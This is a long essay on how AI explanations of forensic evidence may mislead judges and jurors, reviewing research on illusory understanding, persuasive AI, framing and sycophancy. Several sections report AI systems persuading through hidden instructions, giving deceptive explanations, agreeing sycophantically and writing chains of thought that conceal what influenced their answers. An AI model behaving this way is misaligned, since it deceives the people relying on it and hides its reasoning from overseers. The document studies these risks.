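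The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students, according to Akarinohon's *Illusion of explanatory depth*, an online encyclopedia entry. But Rozenblit and Keil got the same result in several variations of it, and found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues. Many jurors unlock their phones with their faces every day, and may feel that they know roughly how face recognition works when they only know how to use it. Easy access to answers may have a similar effect. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly count what they could get from a search engine or an AI as something they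 already know, which would be a hazard for a judge with access to a chatbot.

Later experiments confirm the illusion but suggest it is smaller. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people. In the second, participants who explained a device lowered their average rating of how well they understood it from 3.47 to 3.11. Another group typed out a description of a bedroom instead, and its ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, so about half of the drop was not due to explaining. Participants who explained one device, such as a zipper, also lowered their ratings for others, such as a helicopter.

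In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people in total. Rozenblit and Keil's distinction between mechanisms and other knowledge has weaker support, because *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, which reports six experiments, found the illusion for familiar film plots too.

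The illusion also affects explanations of AI. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, people who had to apply what they had learned from an explanation consistently lowered their opinion of how well they understood the system. A judge who has just read an AI explainer's account of a DNA program could easily try something similar by writing down, without looking back, how the program gets from the sample to its answer. This would soon expose gaps in the judge's understanding, but it wouldn't supply the missing steps or reveal any that the explainer got wrong.

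### Irrelevant science makes explanations more satisfying

People also judge explanations by features unrelated to their quality. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews research in which people preferred longer explanations and liked an explanation more when it named the phenomenon, even though the name explained nothing.

In the best-known demonstration, published in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short accounts of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging other people's knowledge, which just repeats the finding. For some explanations of each kind, Weisberg's team added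 that brain scans traced the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that did not help explain the finding.

The participants were 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But the brain sentence made the bad explanations more satisfying to the untrained participants and the students. It did not have this effect on the experts, who liked the good explanations less when the sentence was included.

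The effect has held up fairly well. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, cite Bennett and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people, which found a mild but clear effect on laypeople. Väth and colleagues' own online study collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people. People with little expertise rated explanations higher when they included neuroscience, and this boost shrank as expertise grew.

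Their more troubling result concerns the bad explanations, which only restated what they were supposed to explain. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the good explanations 0.89 on average and the bad ones 0.20. Even some experienced neuroscientists rated a restatement +2 or +3. Expertise did more to protect people from the irrelevant sentence than to help them notice that an explanation was empty.

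Väth and colleagues also report a classroom version that one of them had run for years, with 887 students and only the curse-of-knowledge example. The students liked the good explanation less when it mentioned the brain, rating it 0.28 instead of 0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2. Results varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. A test of courtroom explanations that relies on one example or a few dozen people could therefore produce a result that easily reverses.

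An explanation of AI evidence can be just as empty. "The system matched the defendant because his face received the highest similarity score" restates the result. Adding that "a deep neural network converted both faces into vectors of 512 numbers" may be accurate and sounds more scientific, but it does not explain why his score was high. None of these experiments tested AI jargon, but it is reasonable to guess that jurors would respond to it as people respond to neuroscience, because Väth and colleagues describe an earlier study that found a similar preference in several other sciences.

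Pictures seem to be less of a problem than words. In their review, *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook found little support for an influential 2008 study's suggestion that brain images make scientific claims more convincing. That study might have led lawyers to worry that a coloured map of the pixels behind a face match would also make the match more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several failures to replicate the 2008 result, and describes the few studies of brain images and jurors as divided. Some pictures probably help. In one experiment in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, people understood a model better when they could see which parts of an image had influenced it.

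### Why an easy explanation can mislead

Even an explanation without jargon can give people false ideas. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four ways of explaining a machine-learning model. One listed how much each piece of information mattered. Another mapped where the model switches from one answer to another. A third stated what would have to be different for the answer to change, and the last described the model's structure.

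Participants found the list and the map easiest to understand, and they did understand the contents of these explanations better. But these two also misled participants the most, because people drew conclusions about things the explanations did not specify. Participants found the description of the model's structure hard to follow and, although it contained a lot of information, not detailed enough.

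This suggests that felt understanding is not worthless. People did understand the easy explanations, but they were wrong about how much they could infer from them. Suppose an explainer tells a jury that the defendant's brow contributed 40% of a face-recognition score and his beard 30%. Everyone can follow that, but a juror might conclude that without the beard the software would have chosen someone else. The percentages don't establish that, because every other bearded man in the gallery would have lost points too. To detect this mistake, a test would have to ask jurors what they think would have happened if the defendant had shaved, not just ask them to repeat the percentages.

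### An experiment in which explanations did little harm

Several earlier studies found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system when it was wrong. The best evidence that this need not happen comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), which asked 208 people to check factual claims with an AI system's help. Each person saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, the AI said whether it was true or false and how certain it was, as a percentage, and participants could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

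One group received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The third group got only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. The AI was wrong about half of the claims.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
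| Usefulness of the explanation when the verdict was wrong, out of 7 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in reliance between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. All three groups used right verdicts more often than wrong ones, by 37 to 39 percentage points, so the explanations did not noticeably change how well people told the two apart.

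Warren and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier fact-checking studies to the kind of explanation. Those studies had used abstract summaries, in which the AI gave general reasons in its own words. In *Show me the evidence*, the AI picked out passages from the documents and explained how each one bore on the verdict. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false and quoted a passage in the first document saying that a windmill on a good site could recover the energy "in three years or less". A reader could look for those words in the document, but would have had no specific passage to check if the AI had only said that modern turbines easily recover the energy used to build them.

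Some participants used the explanations this way. One wrote that reading them sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. Explaining uncertainty worked less well than the researchers had hoped, and one participant called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that tying an explanation to evidence prevents overreliance. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment compared explanations plus evidence with evidence alone. No group received an abstract summary, and other differences between this experiment and earlier studies could explain why their results differ. The experiment was also large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The group that read explanations of the verdict used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than the group without explanations, and a larger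 study might show that this difference is real.

The last row of the table shows that far fewer people opened all the documents when they had an explanation. This did no visible harm when each claim had two short documents and the explanation represented them fairly. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation could also contain selective quotes, and that people might not notice if the documents were longer or more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more, and so most needed to check it, used its explanations more and the documents less.

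Whether people open the documents at all may depend on how convenient it is. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% of the time for some health questions. In this study, the documents opened in the same window, and almost everyone looked at some of them. A footnote that sends a juror to page 212 of exhibit 40 is more like a link to an outside page than a document that opens beside the explanation.

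### Eight judges and a bail score

Judges might use explanations better than people recruited online, since weighing evidence is their job. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting state judges in two US states, who had spent an average of 16 years on the bench. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest if released before trial. It uses nine facts, including the defendant's age, the charge and earlier convictions, to give two scores from 1 to 6. A local framework then turns the scores into a recommendation.

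The researchers added counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the defendant's record that would have changed the system's recommendation. To find these explanations, they changed one fact at a time and kept the changes that led to a different recommendation. A judge might read, for example, that the defendant would have received a more lenient recommendation with one fewer conviction.

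This ought to be useful. If a single old conviction changes the recommendation from release to detention, the judge might want to find out what the conviction was for. If small changes can change the recommendation in either direction, the judge might give it less weight.

The counterfactual explanations didn't change the judges' decisions. The judges talked through invented cases built from real data, making a decision before they saw the counterfactuals and reconsidering it afterwards. At first they mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones, although they had completed a tutorial and answered basic questions about how to read them. Once they understood, they ignored the explanations, because their job was to decide about the defendant in front of them, not someone with a different past. Explicit coaching did not help.

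Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training was the cause. Judges constantly ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's act, but they do not ask what would have happened if the defendant had been a different person. The judges took the counterfactuals, which were about the formula, to be about the defendant.

We cannot estimate how common this reaction is from eight judges who completed about four cases each, and the work is now four years old. But these judges had answered a basic question about an explanation and still misread it in a case, so answering such a question is a weak test of understanding. The work also suggests a better way to phrase counterfactuals for a court. A statement such as "If the image had been slightly brighter, the software would have ranked another man first" concerns the quality of the evidence, which judges already know they must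 assess. They may find it easier to use than a statement about a hypothetical defendant.

### What public defenders see in court

In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with US public defence, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer. They asked about software that the government uses to convict people, mainly face recognition and programs that interpret DNA mixtures. Interviewees said that judges and jurors tended to view this software uncritically, which made its reliability harder to contest. Defenders relied heavily on experts to find possible flaws and explain them to the court, but had trouble finding experts who were available, willing and affordable.

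These impressions come from one side of the case. Defenders remember juries that believed a doubtful match, and have less reason to notice juries that sensibly believed a sound one. Seventeen interviews cannot separate overreliance from justified reliance, because that would require knowing how often the software was right. But defenders do see how rarely a factfinder hears a serious challenge, which no online experiment captures. Several interviewees complained that when a judge did allow them to examine a program rigorously, the prosecution or the software company withdrew the evidence. This helps the defendant in that case, but no court learns whether the program was reliable, and the next jury hears about the program with no record of the dispute.

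Heavy caseloads make this worse. Jin and Salehi cite a report that some public defenders in New Orleans had so many minor cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client. A lawyer that busy would find a clear AI explanation of a DNA program very attractive, and would have no time to find out what it left out.

### From online participants to a jury

Recent mock-jury research on AI helps only indirectly, because it has focused on other questions. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), researchers asked 199 people in the United States to divide the fault for harm involving a generative AI system. About a third put some of the blame on the AI itself. The researchers then told participants that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Much of the AI's share moved to the victim or the system's user.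 A misconception about what an AI system is can therefore cost an injured person money, even if jurors correct it before the trial ends.

In the last phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into compensation. This rarely changed their findings of fault. Those who did change their findings tended to cite a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the legal rule. If jurors behave the same way, their later accounts of why they believed an AI explanation would be unreliable.

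Two other studies are less directly relevant to the question. *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student project, varied whether an expert witness had used AI, and asked participants about the defendant's guilt, the sentence and the expert's credibility. Their answers show whether they believed the expert, not whether they understood the evidence. In *Report on Findings from a Comparison of AI-Assisted and Conventional Jury Trials*, Gikay and Guilfoyne describe a British pilot in which an AI system retrieved and presented exhibits at mock trials in response to voice commands. They wanted to find out whether the system could make trials more efficient and reduce delays.

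The psychological findings probably carry over to jurors better than the figures for reliance do. Jurors are ordinary people facing an unfamiliar machine, and being called for jury service would not cure the illusion of explanatory depth. The reliance figures carry over much less well. Participants in *Show me the evidence* knew that they could choose to do more research, whereas jurors must decide on what the parties gave them. The experiment also had no one arguing with the AI, while at a trial with two competent sides, an opposing lawyer would point out that a quotation was selective. At a trial where the defence has seven minutes and no expert, conditions may be worse than in the experiment, since the jury may also have no easy way to open the underlying documents.

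Jurors also deliberate, so one who understands the evidence can explain it to the others. Nelson Recruiting's *How Mock Jury Research Reveals Whether Jurors Understand Complex Technical Evidence* reports that this happened in a mock-jury experiment with complicated DNA testimony. The company recruits mock jurors for lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the claim is plausible. Deliberation also makes jurors put their understanding into words, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to, and a juror who cannot explain how the software reached its answer may become less certain about it. In the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, though, the drop was less than half a point on a seven-point scale, which may not be enough to stop a confident juror with a clear but mistaken account from persuading the rest. Jin and Salehi recommend including deliberation in studies of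 how people interpret error rates, which would help show whether it corrects more misunderstandings than it spreads.

Until someone runs that experiment with AI explanations, the best choice for a jury is an explanation that quotes the evidence, with the evidence open beside it and short enough to read. For the invented face-recognition report in the previous section, jurors would see the expert's own sentences about well-lit photographs and untested night-time images, instead of being told that the software is "generally reliable but less accurate in poor light". The explanation should also make clear which conclusions don't follow. If it gives a percentage for the beard, for instance, it should state plainly that the percentage doesn't show who would have matched without the beard.

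This approach works only where there is a source to check. A juror can compare a quoted error rate with the expert's report, but no exhibit records why the software gave the defendant's face the score it did.

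## How strongly can an AI explainer persuade?

Jurors who cannot check an explanation of a face match have to judge it by how convincing it seems, and AI systems can be very convincing. In recent experiments, chatbots changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An AI explainer can also sway people without making false claims, by choosing which true figure to give and what to put first. But the experiments took place online with nobody arguing against the AI, so their figures cannot be applied directly to verdicts.

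### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI could persuade people more effectively than skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

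The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
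| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the debaters tried again after studying the AI's technique and what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

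When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, they found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. This fading does little to protect a trial, because jurors usually reach a verdict within days or weeks of hearing the evidence.

### Open argument and hidden argument

AI is much less persuasive when it has to work its argument into conversations about other things. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary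 chatbot for the same period and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The single open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point, with a margin of error that included zero. On a broader set of questions, the hidden argument had a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation. Four in ten people in the hidden group never received the argument, and those who did typically saw about 54 words on the subject in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

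An explanation in court is closer to the open conversation, since the disputed evidence is certain to come up and the audience has to pay attention, but its slant may be hidden. A smaller test in the same project is a closer match. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present it favourably to some people and to give others a balanced account. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the open argument about basic income. So an undisclosed slant had nearly half the effect of an open argument when people had come to discuss the subject, although the topics were different.

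### Persuasion by volume

In the first debating experiment, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation from about 37 to about 12.

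Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up.

Making AI more persuasive can make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible, but the instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under it, 62% of the claims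 from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. A model may make more errors when it has to find many things to say. If so, checking every claim would make an AI explanation more accurate without making it much less persuasive. Twenty correct facts about a face-recognition program's training data, test scores and customers might impress a jury more than the one fact that matters most, the size of the gallery.

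These are 2025 models, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

Personal tailoring and confident wording mattered less to AI's persuasiveness than many people feared. Tailoring the argument to details such as the listener's age, politics and reasons for their opinion added less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments. Confident wording did not explain the AI's lead in 2026, when it used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, though also fewer hedges. The missing hedges could still do harm in court, where a phrase such as "I have not tested any" may be the most important part of an expert's report.

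### Explanations for wrong answers

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI justifies a wrong answer, which is closer to explaining evidence than political argument is. They asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. An AI then labelled each statement true or false, with or without a short explanation, and participants could change their rating.

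A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. This is worrying for any plan that relies on a confident juror to correct the others.

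Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This result is weaker than it sounds because they had not planned the comparison in advance, and because an honest explanation can't shift people's beliefs as far if they already lean towards the right answer.

Participants were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation did not support the conclusion. Jurors might similarly notice that software isn't shown to be accurate by the fact that forty police forces have bought it. They would have more trouble spotting a false claim that the software made no errors in 10,000 tests, because that would be a good reason to think it accurate if it were true.

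The experiment used GPT-3, a very old model, and its materials may contain a mistake. One example in the paper treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. The error does not affect the results for headlines, but researchers who had checked the explanations independently missed it.

### Three true accounts of one face match

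An explainer can also mislead without a wrong answer or a false reason. In the first section's search of one million photographs, any given match had about a 1 in 101 chance of being the culprit. Each of these invented sentences about the defendant's match is true, but each invites a mistake:

| Wording | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|
| "The system wrongly matches 1 person in 10,000, and it matched the defendant." | There is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is innocent. |
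| "About 100 innocent people in this gallery match, and the defendant is one of the people who matched." | The match is worthless as evidence. |
| "A match is 10,000 times as likely if he is the culprit as if he is innocent." | He is 10,000 times as likely to be guilty as innocent. |

The first mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy. The belief that a match is worthless because other people would match too is the defence attorney's fallacy. That belief is wrong because the match still multiplied the odds against the defendant by 10,000, and with other evidence it might be decisive. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, described both fallacies and tested how students reasoned about a feature shared by the defendant and the culprit. Students who saw its frequency expressed as a conditional probability tended to make errors favouring the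 prosecution, while those who saw it expressed as a percentage tended to make errors favouring the defence.

Jonathan Koehler, then at the University of Texas, ran an experiment that closely resembles the face-match example. Mock jurors heard a DNA expert describe the same evidence in one of two ways. One version gave the chance that the suspect would match by coincidence as a percentage, such as 0.1%, while the other gave it as a frequency, such as 1 in 1,000, and drew attention to other people who would match. According to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), a university press release, the versions differed by a single sentence. Times Higher Education reported that 56% of jurors who heard the percentage thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of those who heard the frequency.

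Other research suggests that jurors have trouble judging the strength of a match when it is presented in some formats. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) describes an experiment by Garrett and colleagues on fingerprint software. The software's results took the same form as the third sentence in the table, and jurors gave much the same answer whether the figure was 10 or 100,000. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015), 541 people read about a DNA match or a shoeprint match. Their verdicts reflected the strength of the DNA evidence however the expert expressed it, but reflected the strength of the shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave the chance of a coincidental match. Jurors might respond to face recognition as they do to DNA or as they do to shoeprints, so a court could not assume that a format that works for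 one kind of evidence will work for another.

A court also can't choose a format by asking people which one they find clearest. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 people saw the accuracy of an infection test in two formats. They found counts of people easier to understand than ratios like the one in the table's third sentence, but considered the same test more accurate when they saw the ratios. A party that wanted its software to look good would have a reason to choose the ratios, even though they are less clear.

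Some evidence also suggests that wording matters less in a full report. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, notes that Bali and Martire found no significant effect of format when people read an entire expert report instead of a short extract. But they compared a match probability, a ratio, a verbal description and a plain conclusion, so their result does not show whether mentioning the 100 other people matters. It does suggest that an AI summary of a few lines could mislead people more than the report it replaces.

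A fair explanation of the face match would give the false match rate, the size of the gallery and the number of innocent people likely to match, and would say that the match is still useful evidence. Such an explanation need not confuse jurors. *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, by Nance and Morris, found that jurors tended to give match evidence too little weight, and that a better presentation could partly correct this without leading them into a fallacy. Persuasion by an explainer is therefore not always harmful, because jurors may need persuading that a sound match is useful evidence.

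### When the request favours an answer

The person using the explainer may slant its output without intending to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts for a decision and three against. They asked each model for a neutral summary and then, without asking it to mislead, for a summary on behalf of an institution with an aim, such as a university that wanted more students.

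Even with an aim, the models' summaries included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts. But all 12 models described the facts in more favourable language. A summary might describe a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900", for example. Eleven models also clearly moved favourable facts nearer the beginning. A check for false statements and omissions would have found very little wrong with these summaries. In the face-match case, "the search returned only about 100 other matches" would pass the same check.

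Most of the models showed almost no slant in legal scenarios, and Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal subjects encourage more cautious writing. This is good news for courts, but that caution may not extend to a request to explain software, which a model could easily treat as a technical task. The scenarios also contained only six facts, so the models had little reason to leave any out, and the instructions were much milder than the "0% at fault" prompt in the Watson Grinding trial.

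The wording of a question can slant a language model's answer even when the user doesn't intend it, because models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy). Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models about 42,000 factual questions, with and without a suggested answer. Without a suggestion, the models answered about 57% of the questions correctly. When the user wrote "we think" before a wrong answer and asked what "we" thought, accuracy fell to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

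Lawyers often write "we" on behalf of a client or team, and they could easily tell a chatbot what their own expert concluded before asking about it. Either might produce agreement that looks like independent confirmation. However, the models in this experiment answered short questions from memory. An explainer given the expert's report might accept fewer wrong suggestions.

Newer models resist some kinds of leading wording but not others. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on personal decisions such as what to call a cat. Many recent models were less likely to agree with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and rose in 105 of the 106 models. There is no correct name for a cat, so agreeing was not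 an error. On moral and other debatable questions, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) likewise found that six models generally agreed more with a position when the wording nudged them towards it.

Parikh asked about both options in every pair, and a lawyer could do the same. If the experts disagree about whether the defendant's face shape or his beard produced his score, the lawyer could open a new chat for each theory and ask whether it is right. If the explainer agrees with both theories, neither answer is useful. If it favors the same theory in both chats, its answer did not depend on which theory the lawyer asked about, though it may still be wrong.

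### What a trial changes

The political opinions tested in these experiments rest partly on values, while jurors have to decide what happened, and evidence can show that a factual claim is wrong. This should make jurors harder to mislead when the other side has that evidence. But people often have settled political views, whereas few jurors arrive with any opinion about a false match rate. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected people's opinions on it to be easy to change, and opinions about an unfamiliar algorithm may be just as easy to change.

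Jurors would also usually read or hear an explanation rather than chat with the explainer. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. The messages alone still moved opinions by about 7 points.

None of these AI experiments included an opponent who could reply. Research on DNA evidence gives some reason not to expect too much from one. *Probabilistic DNA evidence* (2015) cites findings that the effect of such evidence is hard to undo once jurors have heard it, even with extensive cross-examination. Drawing attention to errors can also backfire. When Nance and Morris told jurors about relatively high laboratory error rates, this either had no clear effect or made them more likely to convict. But a lawyer replying to a slanted explanation could also give the jury the number it left out, and Koehler's results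 suggest that hearing about the other people who would match can make a large difference.

The court can also limit how much an explainer says, which would make it more practical for the other side to answer every claim. A page limit would not make an explanation harmless, however. In the debating experiments, restricting the length and speed of the AI's responses removed about 4 of its roughly 14 points of persuasive effect, which left it as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

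A judge's instruction that an explanation came from AI would probably do little by itself to make the explanation less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their persuasive effect. Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them doesn't seem to be enough to protect people either. Participants in the open conversation about basic income recognised this very clearly, and the chatbot still changed their minds. More specific warnings may work better. Velez and colleagues cite one 2026 paper reporting that AI is less persuasive when people perceive it as politically biased, and another reporting that a brief lesson about AI helps protect people from political persuasion. Similarly, a judge might tell the jury that one party's expert wrote the prompt, and then show them the prompt.

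The participants in the AI experiments did not deliberate, so the results cannot show whether a group of jurors would correct a slanted explanation or spread it. The research on DNA evidence is only a partial substitute because it tested human experts' testimony, not AI explanations.

The experiments may therefore apply best to people who use an explainer before the trial or outside the courtroom. An expert, or a judge in chambers, who asks a chatbot about a face match is alone with the AI, can ask as many questions as they like and hears no reply from the other side. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges often override risk scores, and in one study they followed the recommendation 70% of the time. But an explainer may persuade judges more than a risk score does, because it can give 37 factual claims in support of a result and answer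 every objection they raise.

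## Can one AI give a true account of another?

A judge who asks a chatbot why face-recognition software picked out the defendant will get an answer that is probably persuasive. Whether it is faithful depends largely on what information the chatbot has. The chatbot may have only the match report. With more access, it could use scores for how much each part of the picture mattered, or a reading of the software's internal activity. If the system being explained is a language model, the chatbot may also be able to use reasoning that the model wrote out.

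| Basis of the explanation | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for how much each input mattered | Which inputs raised or lowered this output | Whether the output is correct |
| The model's own written reasoning | What the model wrote on the way to its answer | Whether something it did not write down changed the answer |
| A second model that sees only inputs and outputs | Patterns in the system's behaviour | Which of several possible causes produced the pattern |
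| Tools that turn internal activity into text | Clues to information the model held but did not mention | Whether the text is accurate, and whether the information affected the output |

Not every basis is available in every case. Face-recognition and DNA programs do not write out any reasoning, for instance.

### Scores for how much each input mattered

The best-known scores are Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them, an analyst runs the system with each combination of inputs present or absent, then averages how much each input adds to the output.

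Take the tuberculosis tool that raised some patients' scores because of the type of X-ray machine. Suppose that input A is a mark at the edge of the image showing that the machine was portable, and input B is a shadow in the lung. These scores are invented:

| Inputs present | Tool's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| A, the machine mark | 0.5 |
| B, the shadow | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If the analyst adds the machine mark (A) first, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3. If the shadow (B) is already there, adding the mark raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. A's credit is the average of the two gains, 0.45. The shadow adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so B's credit is 0.25. The two credits add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

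This would be very useful to a court, because it shows that the equipment affected the tool's score more than the lung did. But the calculation doesn't use the patient's true diagnosis. The credits would be the same, and would still add up, whether or not the patient had tuberculosis, so they can't show whether the tool's output was right.

The credits also don't show what would have happened without the mark. A second tool might score the patient 0.2 with neither input, 0.65 with the mark, 0.45 with the shadow and 0.9 with both. Its credits would again be 0.45 and 0.25. If the hospital flags everyone who scores above 0.4, removing the mark would clear the patient under the original tool, which would give 0.3, but not under the second, which would give 0.45. In the original tool, the two inputs together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method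 splits the extra equally between them. A lawyer who wants to know whether the patient would still have been flagged needs the four scores as well as the credits.

Much also depends on choices the analyst makes before the calculation starts. To remove a shadow from an X-ray, the analyst must replace it with something, such as grey pixels or healthy tissue, and each replacement may produce a different score. The analyst also chooses which inputs to list. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so analysts group inputs or test only a sample of combinations. If an analyst lists only regions of the lung, the machine mark stays in every test image. The starting score is then 0.5, and the calculation attributes the whole rise to 0.9 to the shadow. The arithmetic would be correct, but a jury would hear that the shadow explained everything.

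Developers can also deliberately make explanations of this kind look harmless.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a dispute about an AI agent's conduct, this text looks like a note the agent made at the time about why it acted. It would be excellent evidence if it recorded everything that influenced the agent.

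To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the best-known study of this kind, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that concealed a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged one, so a more detailed account is not necessarily more honest.

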